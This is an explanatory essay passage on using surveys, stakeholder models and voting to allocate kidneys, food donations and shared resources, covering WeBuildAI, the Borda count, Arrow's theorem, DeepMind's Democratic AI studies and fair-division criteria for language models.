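
OPTN has also been working on a score for kidneys from deceased donors. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) set out possible attributes, formulas and weights for public comment between January and March 2025. In the responses collected in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), some commenters called the approach promising and fairer, and some questioned whether very small differences in score mean anything. This matters because a ranking puts one patient ahead of another even if their scores differ by a hundredth of a point.

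HRSA then told OPTN to pause work on new scores. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, says this was mainly because OPTN had limited money and more urgent problems, including donor safety. To resume, OPTN would have to submit a plan for dealing with skipped patients in lung allocation and another for monitoring the next organ to get a score. Lynch gives the heart as an example of the next organ, so a score for kidneys may take even longer. In January, HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) still made further work depend on fixing the problem of skipped patients.

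### When people change their answers

Freedman and colleagues asked each participant about each pair only once. This is common in surveys of moral preferences, but it assumes that people would give the same answer on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this assumption by repeating questions about who should get a kidney, and found that people sometimes changed their answers. The paper warns that an AI tool built on such answers may not match people's values.

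How much this matters depends on why the answers change and what the designer does with them. Suppose that everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer one time in ten, by chance. A pair that would normally split people 60 to 40 would then split them 58 to 42. Random changes like these shrink a majority but don't reverse it, so a large survey can still get the ranking right. Since the ranking was almost all that mattered in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, their method can tolerate quite a lot of this kind of error.

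A system that builds a separate model of each person has less protection from wrong answers. At the same rate, about three of a participant's 28 answers would be wrong, and no other participants' answers would cancel them out. Pooling doesn't help if something shifts many people's answers in the same direction, such as a news story about a young mother who died waiting for a transplant. Freedman and colleagues guarded against one such influence, the order of the patients on the screen, by reversing it for half of the participants.

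### How people reach their answers

Even stable answers may not show how people make their decisions. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed 20 members of the public, regardless of experience, about their views on kidney allocation. The paper argues that a model can be less accurate and lose people's trust if it doesn't reflect how they decide. Twenty interviews can't show how common any way of thinking is, but they let people give reasons, which they can't do by just choosing between two patients.

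A formula can fit the pooled answers well without describing how any participant decides. Suppose that half of the participants consider only age and the other half only drinking. Their pooled answers would split evenly between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker, as if participants were weighing age against drinking. A designer might conclude that the public sees the two patients as equally deserving, even though every participant clearly prefers one of them.

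The reasons also matter when a new case comes up. Someone might count drinking against a patient only if it caused the kidney disease, or think that age matters between 30 and 70 but not between 30 and 40. Freedman and colleagues used only two ages and two levels of drinking, so we can't tell from their scores whether people held these views. Real patients can be any age, and a designer would have to guess how to score patients the survey didn't cover.

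### Undecided people and decisive machines

Some people may find two patients equally deserving and want to leave the decision to chance. Freedman and colleagues' survey did not let them say so, and the Moral Machine's forced choices between crash victims had the same flaw. A 60 to 40 split may therefore come mostly from people who have no preference and choose at random. If so, a lottery would suit most people better than a fixed rule.

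*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares language models with people on choices between transplant patients, and considers indecision as well as moral values. The comparison matters because it would be cheap to survey a model instead of people about thousands of imaginary patients, or to have it rank real ones. A model can agree with the majority on every pair and still treat patients very differently from how people would. If 55 per cent of people favour the younger of two patients, a model that always picks the younger one gives the older patient no chance. A widely used model would also repeat that choice wherever it was used, while a committee with a firm view affects only its own patients.

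A model that declines to choose would also need checking. The tests with life-and-death choices between groups showed that a model that seems balanced can still respond more easily to pressure in one direction than the other. It would be safer to have the model report a tie and let a separate random draw settle it.

### Whether drinking and age should count

Participants who gave heavy drinkers lower priority may have expected them to get fewer years from a new kidney, or may have blamed them for becoming ill. We can't tell from the survey which reason they had. If they were making a medical prediction, doctors' data on survival would be a better basis for the scores than a poll. If they were assigning blame, a hospital that used their preferences would be punishing patients for past behaviour that they can no longer change and that may have been an addiction.

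Age raises the same problem, and the lung score handles it by separating predictions from value judgements. It uses a patient's age, among many other facts, to estimate survival. The five-year limit keeps this from favouring the young too heavily, because someone likely to live 40 more years gets no more points than someone certain to live five. The extra 18.89 points for patients under 18 are openly a value judgement, and people can dispute the number. The score has no separate points for past drinking.

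This suggests using data to settle the predictions and the public's views to help settle the values. Medical training doesn't make someone an expert on those values. Freedman and colleagues remark that it seems to help little in deciding how much it should matter that a patient has small children. They want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part in any real exercise to set the values.

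The main argument for including such preferences is that ties have to be broken somehow. If the software picks the first solution it finds, the outcome may depend on the order in which the pairs joined the database. Committees already set weights for kidney exchanges, often without much explanation, and Freedman and colleagues note that the weights in the US exchange depend partly on which hospital registered the pair. Even choosing by lottery assumes that a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old have equal claims.

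The reply is correct, but it shows only that someone has to choose a rule, not that the rule should follow the majority's opinion of the patients. A lottery also has an advantage for the people who stand to lose. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the scores saved no additional patients, so nobody could tell a patient who went without a transplant because of a low score that the rule had saved more lives.

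As a compromise, a weighted lottery could make each patient's chance of winning a tie equal to the share of people who would choose that patient. A young heavy drinker would then beat an old light drinker 60 per cent of the time instead of always. The lottery would do little for the least popular patients. Against the most popular patient, a 70-year-old who used to drink heavily and has had skin cancer would win about three times in a thousand.

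## Food donations: letting models of the stakeholders vote

412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, worked with the people who run, supply and depend on its service, whereas most of the people who answered the kidney survey had no part in running a transplant service. The charity's volunteers collect surplus food from donors such as grocery stores and take it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a model of each participant's views and had the models vote on where each donation should go.

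The charity wanted an algorithm for two reasons. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to find recipients for more than 100 donations. Dispatchers also often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations ended up with 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, because donors are often in wealthier areas. The staff were unsure how to balance need against distance.

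### Building a model of each participant

The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (a couple who answered together counted as one) and six people from donor organisations. Each began by answering 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, the poverty rate in their clients' neighbourhood, how many clients they served and how long ago they last received food. Lee and colleagues left out addresses and types of organisation, because these might hint at the clients' race, gender or age and bias the answers.

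The researchers used these answers to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each factor, much as Noothigattu and colleagues had done for the Moral Machine. Participants who continued also wrote their own rule by assigning points to the factors. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their learned models.

Fifteen people finished the process and chose between their two models without being told which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new questions, the learned models agreed with their owners' answers 83 per cent of the time on average, and the rules 78 per cent. Individual results varied widely. One volunteer's learned model was right only 56 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while that person's rule was right 80 per cent of the time.

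The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule over the learned model, although the rule matched 76 per cent of his answers and the model matched 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but she put more weight on travel time when choosing between pairs of options, because the questions reminded her of daily operations. She chose the learned model because she found it more practical. Her answers seem to have changed because she was asked a different kind of question, whereas answers about kidneys sometimes changed when researchers repeated the same question.

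### The Borda count

For each donation, every model ranks all eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. With three recipients, a model's first choice gets 2 points, its second gets 1 and its last gets 0. The recipient with the most points wins.

Suppose that a donation could go to a nearby shelter, a pantry a little further away or a distant after-school club in a poor neighbourhood. In this invented example, everyone in a group has the same ranking, and the groups have the voting power they had in the real project:

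| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Pantry | Club |
| Recipients | 24 | Club | Pantry | Shelter |
| Volunteers | 19 | Club | Pantry | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Club | Shelter |

The pantry gets 46 + 24 + 19 + (2 × 11) = 111 points, the club gets 97 and the shelter gets 92. The pantry wins, although only the donors put it first. If only first choices counted, the shelter would win with 46 votes. If each of the 23 participants had one vote in the Borda count, the club would win with 34 points, against 29 for the pantry and 6 for the shelter.

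The Borda count uses only the order of the options, so nobody can gain influence by having larger weights, the way one voter did in the averaged crash model. The method is also fairly robust to errors in the models. Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers on the project, explains in a lecture that random errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true scores are far enough apart. Errors that many models share could still reverse it.

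### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, so if the group prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders those two.
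- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The Borda count fails the fourth condition. Suppose a second after-school club opens next to the first, and everyone ranks it just below the first. With four options, a first choice is worth 3 points. The original club now gets 197 points and the pantry 168, so the club wins, even though nobody has changed how they rank the club against the pantry. The charity had 380 eligible recipients, so near-duplicates are a realistic problem. Its system limits the effect by showing the top twelve to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

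Other methods have different flaws and can produce different winners. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known methods each pick a different winner. Voting is still usable despite Arrow's theorem, but someone has to decide which flaw matters least for the task.

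### Who votes, and with how much weight

All but one of the participants thought a group's voting power should depend on its role. Lee and colleagues averaged their suggestions, which gave 46 per cent to staff, 24 to recipients, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. They then divided each group's share equally among its members, so each staff member had about 15 votes out of 100, each recipient or volunteer about 3, and each donor a little under 2.

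Participants gave the staff the most power because the staff manage the whole operation and know it best. Donors got the least because their role ends when the food leaves their premises, and the donors agreed. This reasoning is convincing for practical matters, such as whether a volunteer will accept a 12-mile drive, but weaker for deciding how much poverty should count, where experience of dispatching food gives the staff no special authority. The staff put much more weight on travel time and the last donation than on other factors, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly. Giving the staff nearly half the votes therefore shifted the balance towards their priorities.

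The people who eat the food had no vote themselves, but employees of recipient organisations represented them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity didn't have their contact details. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers say reflects who volunteers and works for nonprofits in Pittsburgh. The researchers planned to recruit more widely and include clients in the next version.

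Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting with everyone a system affects. If asking them all isn't feasible, designers could select a representative sample or let people elect representatives. They add that AI developers may have reasons to depart from one person, one vote, such as some people having more experience, and they leave open whether democratic norms should apply. In Pittsburgh, participants chose the weights themselves, but a different group might have chosen different ones.

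### Effects on past donations

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018. They compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made:

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
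| Gini index (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poorer areas, without longer drives. The dispatchers' habits left room to improve on both need and distance, although the staff had expected a trade-off between them.

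However, the simulation accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepts, but not for recipients who do not answer the phone or have no space that day. A dispatcher who then calls somewhere further away looks less efficient in the records than the algorithm does in the simulation.

The results also don't show that the voting caused the improvement. Choosing recipients at random spread the donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. A simple rule that favoured nearby organisations with no recent donation might also have done well. The researchers could have measured what the other groups' votes contributed by comparing the full vote with a vote among the staff's models alone.

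### Fairness and trust

All participants said they saw the algorithm and the charity as fairer and more trustworthy because of the charity's concern for fairness and its openness to several groups. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, in some cases because they saw how hard the decisions were. The staff also learned that some of them favoured medium-sized organisations and others larger ones, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than the staff had assumed.

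One volunteer, by contrast, trusted the charity less after seeing everyone's models and learning that its staff gave little weight to income, poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because so many people had helped to build it, but she was glad that a person would make the final decision.

The interviews are weak evidence about how the public would react. The participants had chosen to take part, spent hours with the researchers and then gave their opinions to those same researchers. An organisation that had no part in designing the new system and lost donations under it might be much less satisfied.

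### Voting on how a chatbot should behave

Conitzer and colleagues argue that training language models also requires an explicit choice of voting rule. Training from human feedback usually pools people's comparisons as if they all reflected one scale of quality. In some standard methods, this amounts to a Borda count, which suits chatbots poorly because their possible answers often include near-duplicates.

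Conitzer and colleagues want developers to decide openly who gives feedback, what form it takes, and how to combine it. They expect this to make systems fairer, less likely to miss something important, and more acceptable to the public. In one proposal, a jury ranks each set of answers, and a voting rule combines the rankings before training. In another, a model predicts how different people would rate an answer, and a representative set of these simulated people votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later work, covers proofs that some training methods violate desirable properties of voting rules.

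The proposal to use simulated people resembles the Pittsburgh system, but each Pittsburgh model represented a real person, and those who finished the process had inspected their models and chosen between them. A prediction of what a 60-year-old nurse would prefer doesn't represent a particular person who could correct it. The Pittsburgh models also used only eight factors, whereas a chatbot's answers can differ in many more ways.

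### Preferences or agreed standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) objects to treating people's combined preferences as the target at all. It argues that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. Preferences are useful as evidence of what the standards require. The paper argues that much existing training already works this way, since the people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is harmless or helpful, not whether they would personally like to receive it.

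Suppose the manager of a small pantry wants every donation to go to small pantries because she runs one. A system that adds up preferences would count her wish like any other, but one that follows a standard for distributing food would disregard it, because her own benefit is no reason for the charity to choose her pantry.

Participants in the Pittsburgh system voted on what the charity should do, and Lee and colleagues interpret each model as a judgement about what benefits society rather than the voter. But the system combined these judgements by voting, without asking participants to agree on a standard. The division of power between the groups was also an average of what people suggested.

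The researchers' interpretation doesn't guarantee that participants voted impartially. An organisation's size and the poverty rate around it change slowly, so its manager could expect to gain over time by favouring organisations like it, though the gain would be small with about 3 votes in 100. Lee and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to gain by voting strategically, because each model takes part in many unpredictable decisions, but that is true only of a single donation.

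An agreed standard could have settled part of the problem. Everyone gave priority to poorer areas over richer ones, and every group had distance among its three most important factors. But participants disagreed about how to balance the factors, and about whether larger or smaller organisations should come first. A standard requiring dispatchers to consider both need and distance wouldn't determine whether they should send food five miles further to reach a poorer area. Requiring agreement on an exact trade-off could also let one stubborn group block the decision. The charity could have used agreed standards to exclude some choices and a vote to choose among the rest.

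### The cost of taking part, and what dispatchers use

The 15 participants who finished each attended four or five sessions over a year, most about an hour long, at $10 an hour. At five hours each, their pay would have come to about $750. The researchers' time running the sessions and building the models cost more. Eight people dropped out, including four of the six donors, but the models built from their early answers still counted in the final vote. People without spare time are less likely to join at all. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can skip this effort when its goal is clear, such as keeping drives short, and recommend participation when the goal itself is in dispute.

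Repeating the process elsewhere would take much more work, since 23 people in Pittsburgh can't speak for other cities. According to UT Austin's *Current Projects*, Lee's research group is still exploring how to extend the approach while respecting local goals. Commenting on a service takes much less time than building a model. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language-model tool, built with 412 Food Rescue, that sorts volunteers' comments and identifies recipients that need attention. Volunteers can report problems this way, but they can't vote on who receives the food.

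Lee and colleagues planned to put the voting system into use, but there is no public sign that it ever allocated real donations. Procaccia's 2026 lecture still presents only the results on past records. 412 Food Rescue's dispatchers instead use a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which also grew out of research with Lee. Food Rescue Hero, which runs the software, explains in *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* that the tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves others up the list if they are close to the donor or haven't received food for a while. It does not describe any vote among models of stakeholders.

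The tool doesn't use data on food insecurity either, because the available figures don't cover all the areas where the software operates. The ranking does take into account distance and time since the last donation, which are close to the two factors that the charity's staff cared about most in 2019. The ranking factors that Food Rescue Hero describes don't include poverty, income or access to food, which the volunteer wanted to give more weight.

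## Sharing rules learned from how people play and vote

The food charity's models voted on one donation at a time. People can also vote on a general rule for dividing things, and an AI system can search for a rule that would win such a vote. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this with a version of the public goods game in which one player may start each round with more money than the others. They later trained a similar system to manage a shared resource that grows back.

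### Changing the players or changing the rules

Most of the machines described so far, such as a prosocial car or a Kantian language model, face the same payoffs as a selfish player but rank the outcomes differently. A designer can instead leave people's preferences alone and change the rules so that even a selfish player gains less by free-riding. Bridge tolls do this, as did the fines that kept contributions high in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

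Changing the players has practical limits. In the four-player pot game, one person who cares too little about fairness can stop the other three from giving, and real people, such as a fishing crew, can't be fine-tuned. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski rejected modifying the rewards of simulated harvesters because they expect that persuading people to harvest more sustainably will not solve most real problems of this kind. Good intentions may not be enough either. *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) found that most people struggle to learn to act sustainably even when their partners are willing to cooperate, partly because it is hard to learn how the resource and the other people respond.

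Interventions that don't change people's payoffs may not have lasting effects. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people a default amount to take from a shared resource. A low default made them take less, but only temporarily.

Changing the rules does not settle whose preferences to encode, because someone still has to decide what a good rule should achieve. DeepMind's researchers trained their first rule to win votes and their later one to maximise the players' total earnings.

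### One round under three rules

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four people play ten rounds at a time. In each round, one player received 10 coins. The other three each received the same amount, which was between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. All four privately chose how many coins to put in a common fund. The fund then grew by 60 per cent, and a rule determined how to divide it. The researchers started with three simple rules, which they named after political philosophies:

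- **Equal shares (strict egalitarian):** every player gets a quarter of the fund.
- **By contribution (libertarian):** each player gets back 1.6 coins for every coin they put in.
- **By effort (liberal egalitarian):** each player's payment depends on what fraction of their own coins they put in, so giving 4 coins out of 4 counts as much as giving 10 out of 10.

Suppose the players start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The table shows how many coins a player has at the end of the round if the other three give everything.

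| | Equal shares | By contribution | By effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer player gives everything | 8.8 | 16 | 8.8 |
| Richer player gives nothing | 14.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Poorer player gives everything | 8.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Poorer player gives nothing | 11.2 | 4 | 4 |

Under equal shares, each player gains by free-riding, as in the earlier pot game. The richer player even does worse under full cooperation, ending with 8.8 coins, than if nobody gave anything, which would leave this player with 10.

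Payment by contribution removes the temptation to free-ride, because a player gets back 1.6 coins for every coin given. But it widens the gap between the richer player and the others from 6 coins to 9.6. Payment by effort closes the gap when everyone gives everything. It makes giving worthwhile for the poorer players, but the richer player does better by keeping all 10 coins.

In an experiment with 756 people, contributions mostly followed this pattern. They fell over time under equal shares and rose under payment by contribution. Under payment by effort, poorer players learned to give more but the richer player did not.

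Another rule could in principle do better than all three. If everyone gives everything, the fund holds 35.2 coins. Paying the richer player 11 and the others about 8.1 each would leave all four with more than they started with, and the poorer players would get more than under payment by contribution. But a rule also has to cover every other combination of contributions, and people's contributions depend on the rule. There are far too many possible rules to test on people one by one.

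### Training a rule to win votes

Koster and colleagues therefore did most of the search with simulated players:

1. They collected data from about 4,000 people who played under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people, so that each simulated player chose its contribution based on what had happened so far in the game.
3. They gave the simulated players a formula for voting between two rules, based on how people had voted in the early data.
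4. They used reinforcement learning to adjust a new rule over 10,000 updates, so that it won as many simulated votes as possible against payment by effort. That was the strongest of the simple rules in simulated elections.
5. They tested the result on new people, added the new data to the old, and repeated the process.

The voting formula is based on how much a rule pays a player relative to the coins that player starts with. If one rule pays a player one endowment more than the other in total over ten rounds, the simulated player votes for it about 80 per cent of the time. This gives poorer players a lot of influence. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, an extra coin changes a poorer player's score five times as much as the richer player's, and there are three poorer players. Koster and colleagues chose this weighting because payment relative to endowment best predicted people's votes, rather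 than to favour the poor.

In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in random order. Players then voted on which rule to use in four more rounds for money. Each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The players did not know how either rule had been designed.

| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule | Share |
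|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| By contribution | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| By effort | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Learned from self-interested simulated players | 421 of 736 | 57% |

The learned rule's narrow lead over payment by effort came from groups with little or no inequality. It won 64.5 per cent of the votes when everyone had 10 coins, but only 47.4 per cent across the two most unequal settings. Koster and colleagues conclude that the two rules were equally good in those settings. But the preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), also reports each setting separately, and the learned rule won only 44 per cent when one player had 10 coins and the other three had 2 each. Most players in that setting preferred payment by effort, which can be stated in one sentence.

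### What the learned rule rewards

The learned rule resembles payment by effort with a penalty for free-riding. It favours players who give a large fraction of what they have, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. Suppose the richer player gives 3 coins out of 10 and the others each give all 4 of theirs. Payment by effort would return about 2.2 coins to the richer player, while the learned rule would return close to zero and leave the difference to the others.

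The rule learned from self-interested simulated players shows why the human data mattered. It paid mainly the poorer players, who had three of the four votes. When real people played under it, the richer players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. The rule did not win a majority even in the most unequal groups. When everyone started with 10 coins, it did about as well as the rule learned from human data, so a simple model of selfish players may be good enough when there is no inequality.

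Koster and colleagues also compared the learned rule with human judgement. They trained 61 former players for up to an hour as referees, who divided the fund and were paid £2 for every vote they won. A further 244 people, with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, played under one of the referees and under the learned rule. The learned rule won 62 per cent of the votes. The referees' payments depended less on contributions, and they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of their small endowments. However, the referees had seen only a few practice games, while the learned rule came from millions of simulated ones.

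### Majorities and fairness

A rule trained to win votes can succeed by taking from a minority, much as averaging people's crash preferences can override a minority's views. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider it less acute here, because disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones in real income distributions. They suggest that designers could add protections for minorities to the training objective, just as many countries protect minorities by law.

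Their reply works when the minority is rich. In this game, the richer player also has some protection because the others need the money. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, a richer player who gives nothing removes 16 of the 35.2 coins the fund could hold. But if three players had 10 coins and one had 2, the fund would lose only 3.2 of 51.2 coins when the poorer player gave nothing. A rule could ignore that player and still win three votes out of four. The final tests did not include such a group, since every group had either one richer player or none.

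A popular rule isn't necessarily just, either. After voting, players said which rule was fairer, which would make everyone better off and which would make them personally better off. All three answers helped predict their votes, but the one about their own earnings was by far the best predictor. The votes therefore mainly show which rule paid most people better, and only partly which rule they thought was right.

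Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling this method "Democratic AI". They argue that democracy also needs political leadership, organised groups and public deliberation, in which people may change their minds. The simulated voters can't deliberate, because their formula depends only on payments. Sætra and colleagues worry that calling such systems democratic could make it easier for governments to replace citizens' involvement with technical optimisation.

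Koster and colleagues say that they do not support government by AI and that elected representatives should decide whether to adopt any rule the method finds. Oliver Hauser, an economist on the project, says in a University of Exeter news release (2022) that training on votes keeps humans "in the loop". Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) concede in a later review, *Deep mechanism design*, that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy.

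The objection to the name is fair, but the votes are still better evidence than many of the surveys described earlier. The players had tried both rules with their own money at stake before they voted, while people surveyed about crashes or kidneys had no experience of the policies they were choosing.

### A shared pool that grows back

In the 2022 game, players received new coins every round regardless of what they had done before. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a game where taking too much now leaves less for later, as in a fishery.

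The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, an allocator offers some of it to four players, who decide how much to return and keep the rest as earnings. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent. If the pool falls to zero, it can't recover.

Suppose the allocator offers each player 50 units. If everyone keeps 29 per cent, or about 14 units, the rest grows back to 200 and the game can continue forever. A player who keeps all 50 earns about 36 more in that round, but the pool shrinks to 150.

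Koster and colleagues tested three simple allocators. One divided the pool equally, another divided it in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and the third weighted these two methods equally. The proportional allocator punishes free-riding severely. A player who returns nothing receives nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and are permanently excluded from the game.

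The researchers trained their own allocator much as before, by building simulated players from 537 games and using reinforcement learning. But this time the goal was to maximise the players' total earnings, and the allocator could remember earlier rounds. They then tested all four allocators on 160 new groups, 40 per allocator. The table includes the Gini index of the players' earnings, where a lower figure means more equal earnings.

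| Allocator | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | about 10 |
| Mixed | 30% | about 10 |
| Proportional | 60% | just under 40 |
| Learned | 65% | just over 20 |

The pool lasted significantly longer under the learned allocator than under the equal and mixed ones, but not significantly longer than under the proportional one. No game under the proportional allocator finished with all four players active, and sometimes a single person kept the pool going. Under the learned allocator, all four were still active in 55 per cent of the games that lasted to the end, and total earnings were about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional allocator.

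Koster and colleagues also simulated much longer games. The pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the learned allocator, 105 under the proportional one and 32 under the equal one. These figures are less reliable than the results with people because they come from simulated players and varied greatly from game to game.

The learned allocator typically stopped making offers to low contributors for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back in. Koster and colleagues compare this to forgiving versions of tit for tat, which punish a defection but soon return to cooperating. The allocator was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was nearly full.

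### A simpler rule that people preferred

A neural network's policy is hard to explain to the people it affects, so Koster and colleagues wrote a formula that imitates it. The formula combines equal and proportional sharing, and the weight on equal sharing is the pool's size as a fraction of 200, raised to the power 22. The high power means that the weight is close to zero unless the pool is almost full. The formula gives these offers to someone who returned nothing in the previous round:

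| Units in the pool | Weight on equal sharing | Offer to the player |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

At 150 units, the player is effectively excluded. The others can then rebuild the pool, and when it is nearly full, the player gets enough to take part again. In simulations, formulas that readmitted players sooner did worse because they offered those players too little to contribute much.

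In an experiment with 40 new groups per allocator, the formula and the learned allocator both produced higher total earnings than the proportional one. Their totals did not differ detectably from each other, but the formula divided earnings more equally. Koster and colleagues then retrained the learned allocator on 990 games and compared it with the formula, using 80 groups for each. The retrained version produced somewhat higher earnings but divided them less equally.

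Players clearly preferred the formula. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. Training a rule to maximise total earnings could therefore produce different results from training it to win votes, even with the same players.

However, the comparison wasn't entirely even. The researchers told one set of players how the formula worked, but told the other only that the learned allocator aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may have preferred the formula partly because it came with an explanation. That would still be a practical advantage, since nobody could have explained the learned allocator as clearly.

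In a last experiment, telling players the sustainable amount did not make the proportional allocator work as well as the retrained one. Groups played three games in a row under one of the two allocators. Those with the proportional allocator read that keeping 29 per cent would sustain the pool indefinitely. They still earned less than the other groups in all three games, and their earnings fell from the first game to the third while the other groups' earnings rose.

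### From games to institutions

In both experiments, people in the UK and the US played for less than an hour for small sums, up to £8 in the 2022 experiment. Koster and colleagues present the 2022 work as a research method, not as something governments should deploy, and they say the principles behind the 2025 allocator are not guaranteed to hold in more complex settings. They also point out that the 2025 players were allocated a share of the pool, whereas people who share a fishery can often take what they like. An allocator could exclude a fishing crew for three rounds only if someone could keep its boat in the harbour.

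Real institutions also have less information than the learned rules used. The 2022 rule depends on how much each player has, which nobody could hide in the game. Suppose the player with 10 coins could report having only 4 and put in those 4, as the others do. Payment by effort would return 6.4 coins, and with the 6 hidden coins the player would end with 12.4. If the same player reported honestly, they would end with 8.8 by giving everything or 10 by giving nothing, so the rule would reward hiding wealth, a problem tax authorities also face.

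A version of this problem arose in simulation in an earlier project, the AI Economist. Tacchetti and colleagues describe how it used reinforcement learning to train both a tax policy and the artificial workers being taxed. Some workers learned to move income between tax years to pay less. The policy taxed all incomes at marginal rates above 50 per cent and some lower incomes at up to 80 per cent, which few voters would accept. This supports the case for training on human data, as in the vote-trained rule.

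Later work has extended the 2022 method in other ways. One version, HCMD-zero, starts from a random rule and asks people to vote between two games played under it. Chance makes the games differ, so the votes give a first indication of what people prefer. The system trains a better rule on those votes and repeats the process with new players. Researchers therefore no longer have to choose the rival rules, a choice that could influence what the system learns. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. In another version, the simulated players learn from experience while the rule is being trained, instead of copying earlier human play. The resulting rule also encouraged contributions from new groups of people.

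Tacchetti and colleagues warn that none of these methods is guaranteed to resist manipulation. Players who know that their choices will train the rule may play differently. For example, richer players could refuse to contribute during data collection whenever their payments were low. The simulated players would learn to do the same, and the system would have to pay richer players more to keep the fund going.

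## Language models that divide scarce goods

Koster and colleagues gave each of their systems a goal, such as winning votes or maximising total earnings. But people can also ask a general language model to divide something fairly without saying what fair means. The model's answers then follow some standard that nobody chose, and researchers have to work out what that standard is.

### What counts as a fair share

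Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla inherit six objects and don't want to sell them. Anna values the clock at 25, the painting at 20, the rug at 15, the lamp at 12, the mirror at 10 and the radio at 8, which makes 90 in total. From her point of view, a division can meet any of these criteria:

- **Envy-freeness:** her share is worth at least as much to her as either of the others.
- **Proportionality:** her share is worth at least a third of the total, which is 30.
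- **Envy-freeness up to one good:** if she envies another share, removing one object from it would end the envy.
- **Maximin share:** her share is worth at least as much as she could guarantee herself by sorting the objects into three piles and taking the worst one. The best she can do is piles worth 33, 30 and 27, so the threshold is 27.
- **Proportionality up to one good:** her share would reach 30 if she could add one object from someone else's.

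| Anna receives | Value to her | Value to her of the other shares | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, radio | 33 | 30 and 27 | All five |
| Painting, mirror | 30 | 40 and 20 | All except envy-freeness |
| Rug, lamp | 27 | 55 and 8 | Maximin share, proportionality up to one good |
| Clock | 25 | 35 and 30 | Both "up to one good" criteria |
| Radio | 8 | 45 and 37 | Proportionality up to one good |

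In the third row, one of the others has the clock, the painting and the mirror. Without the clock, that share would still be worth 30 to Anna, so she would still envy it.

The last three criteria are weaker versions of the first two, which are often impossible to meet when the objects can't be divided. If two people want a single clock, one of them has to go without. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) note in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* that a division that is envy-free up to one good always exists.

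### The same questions for people and models

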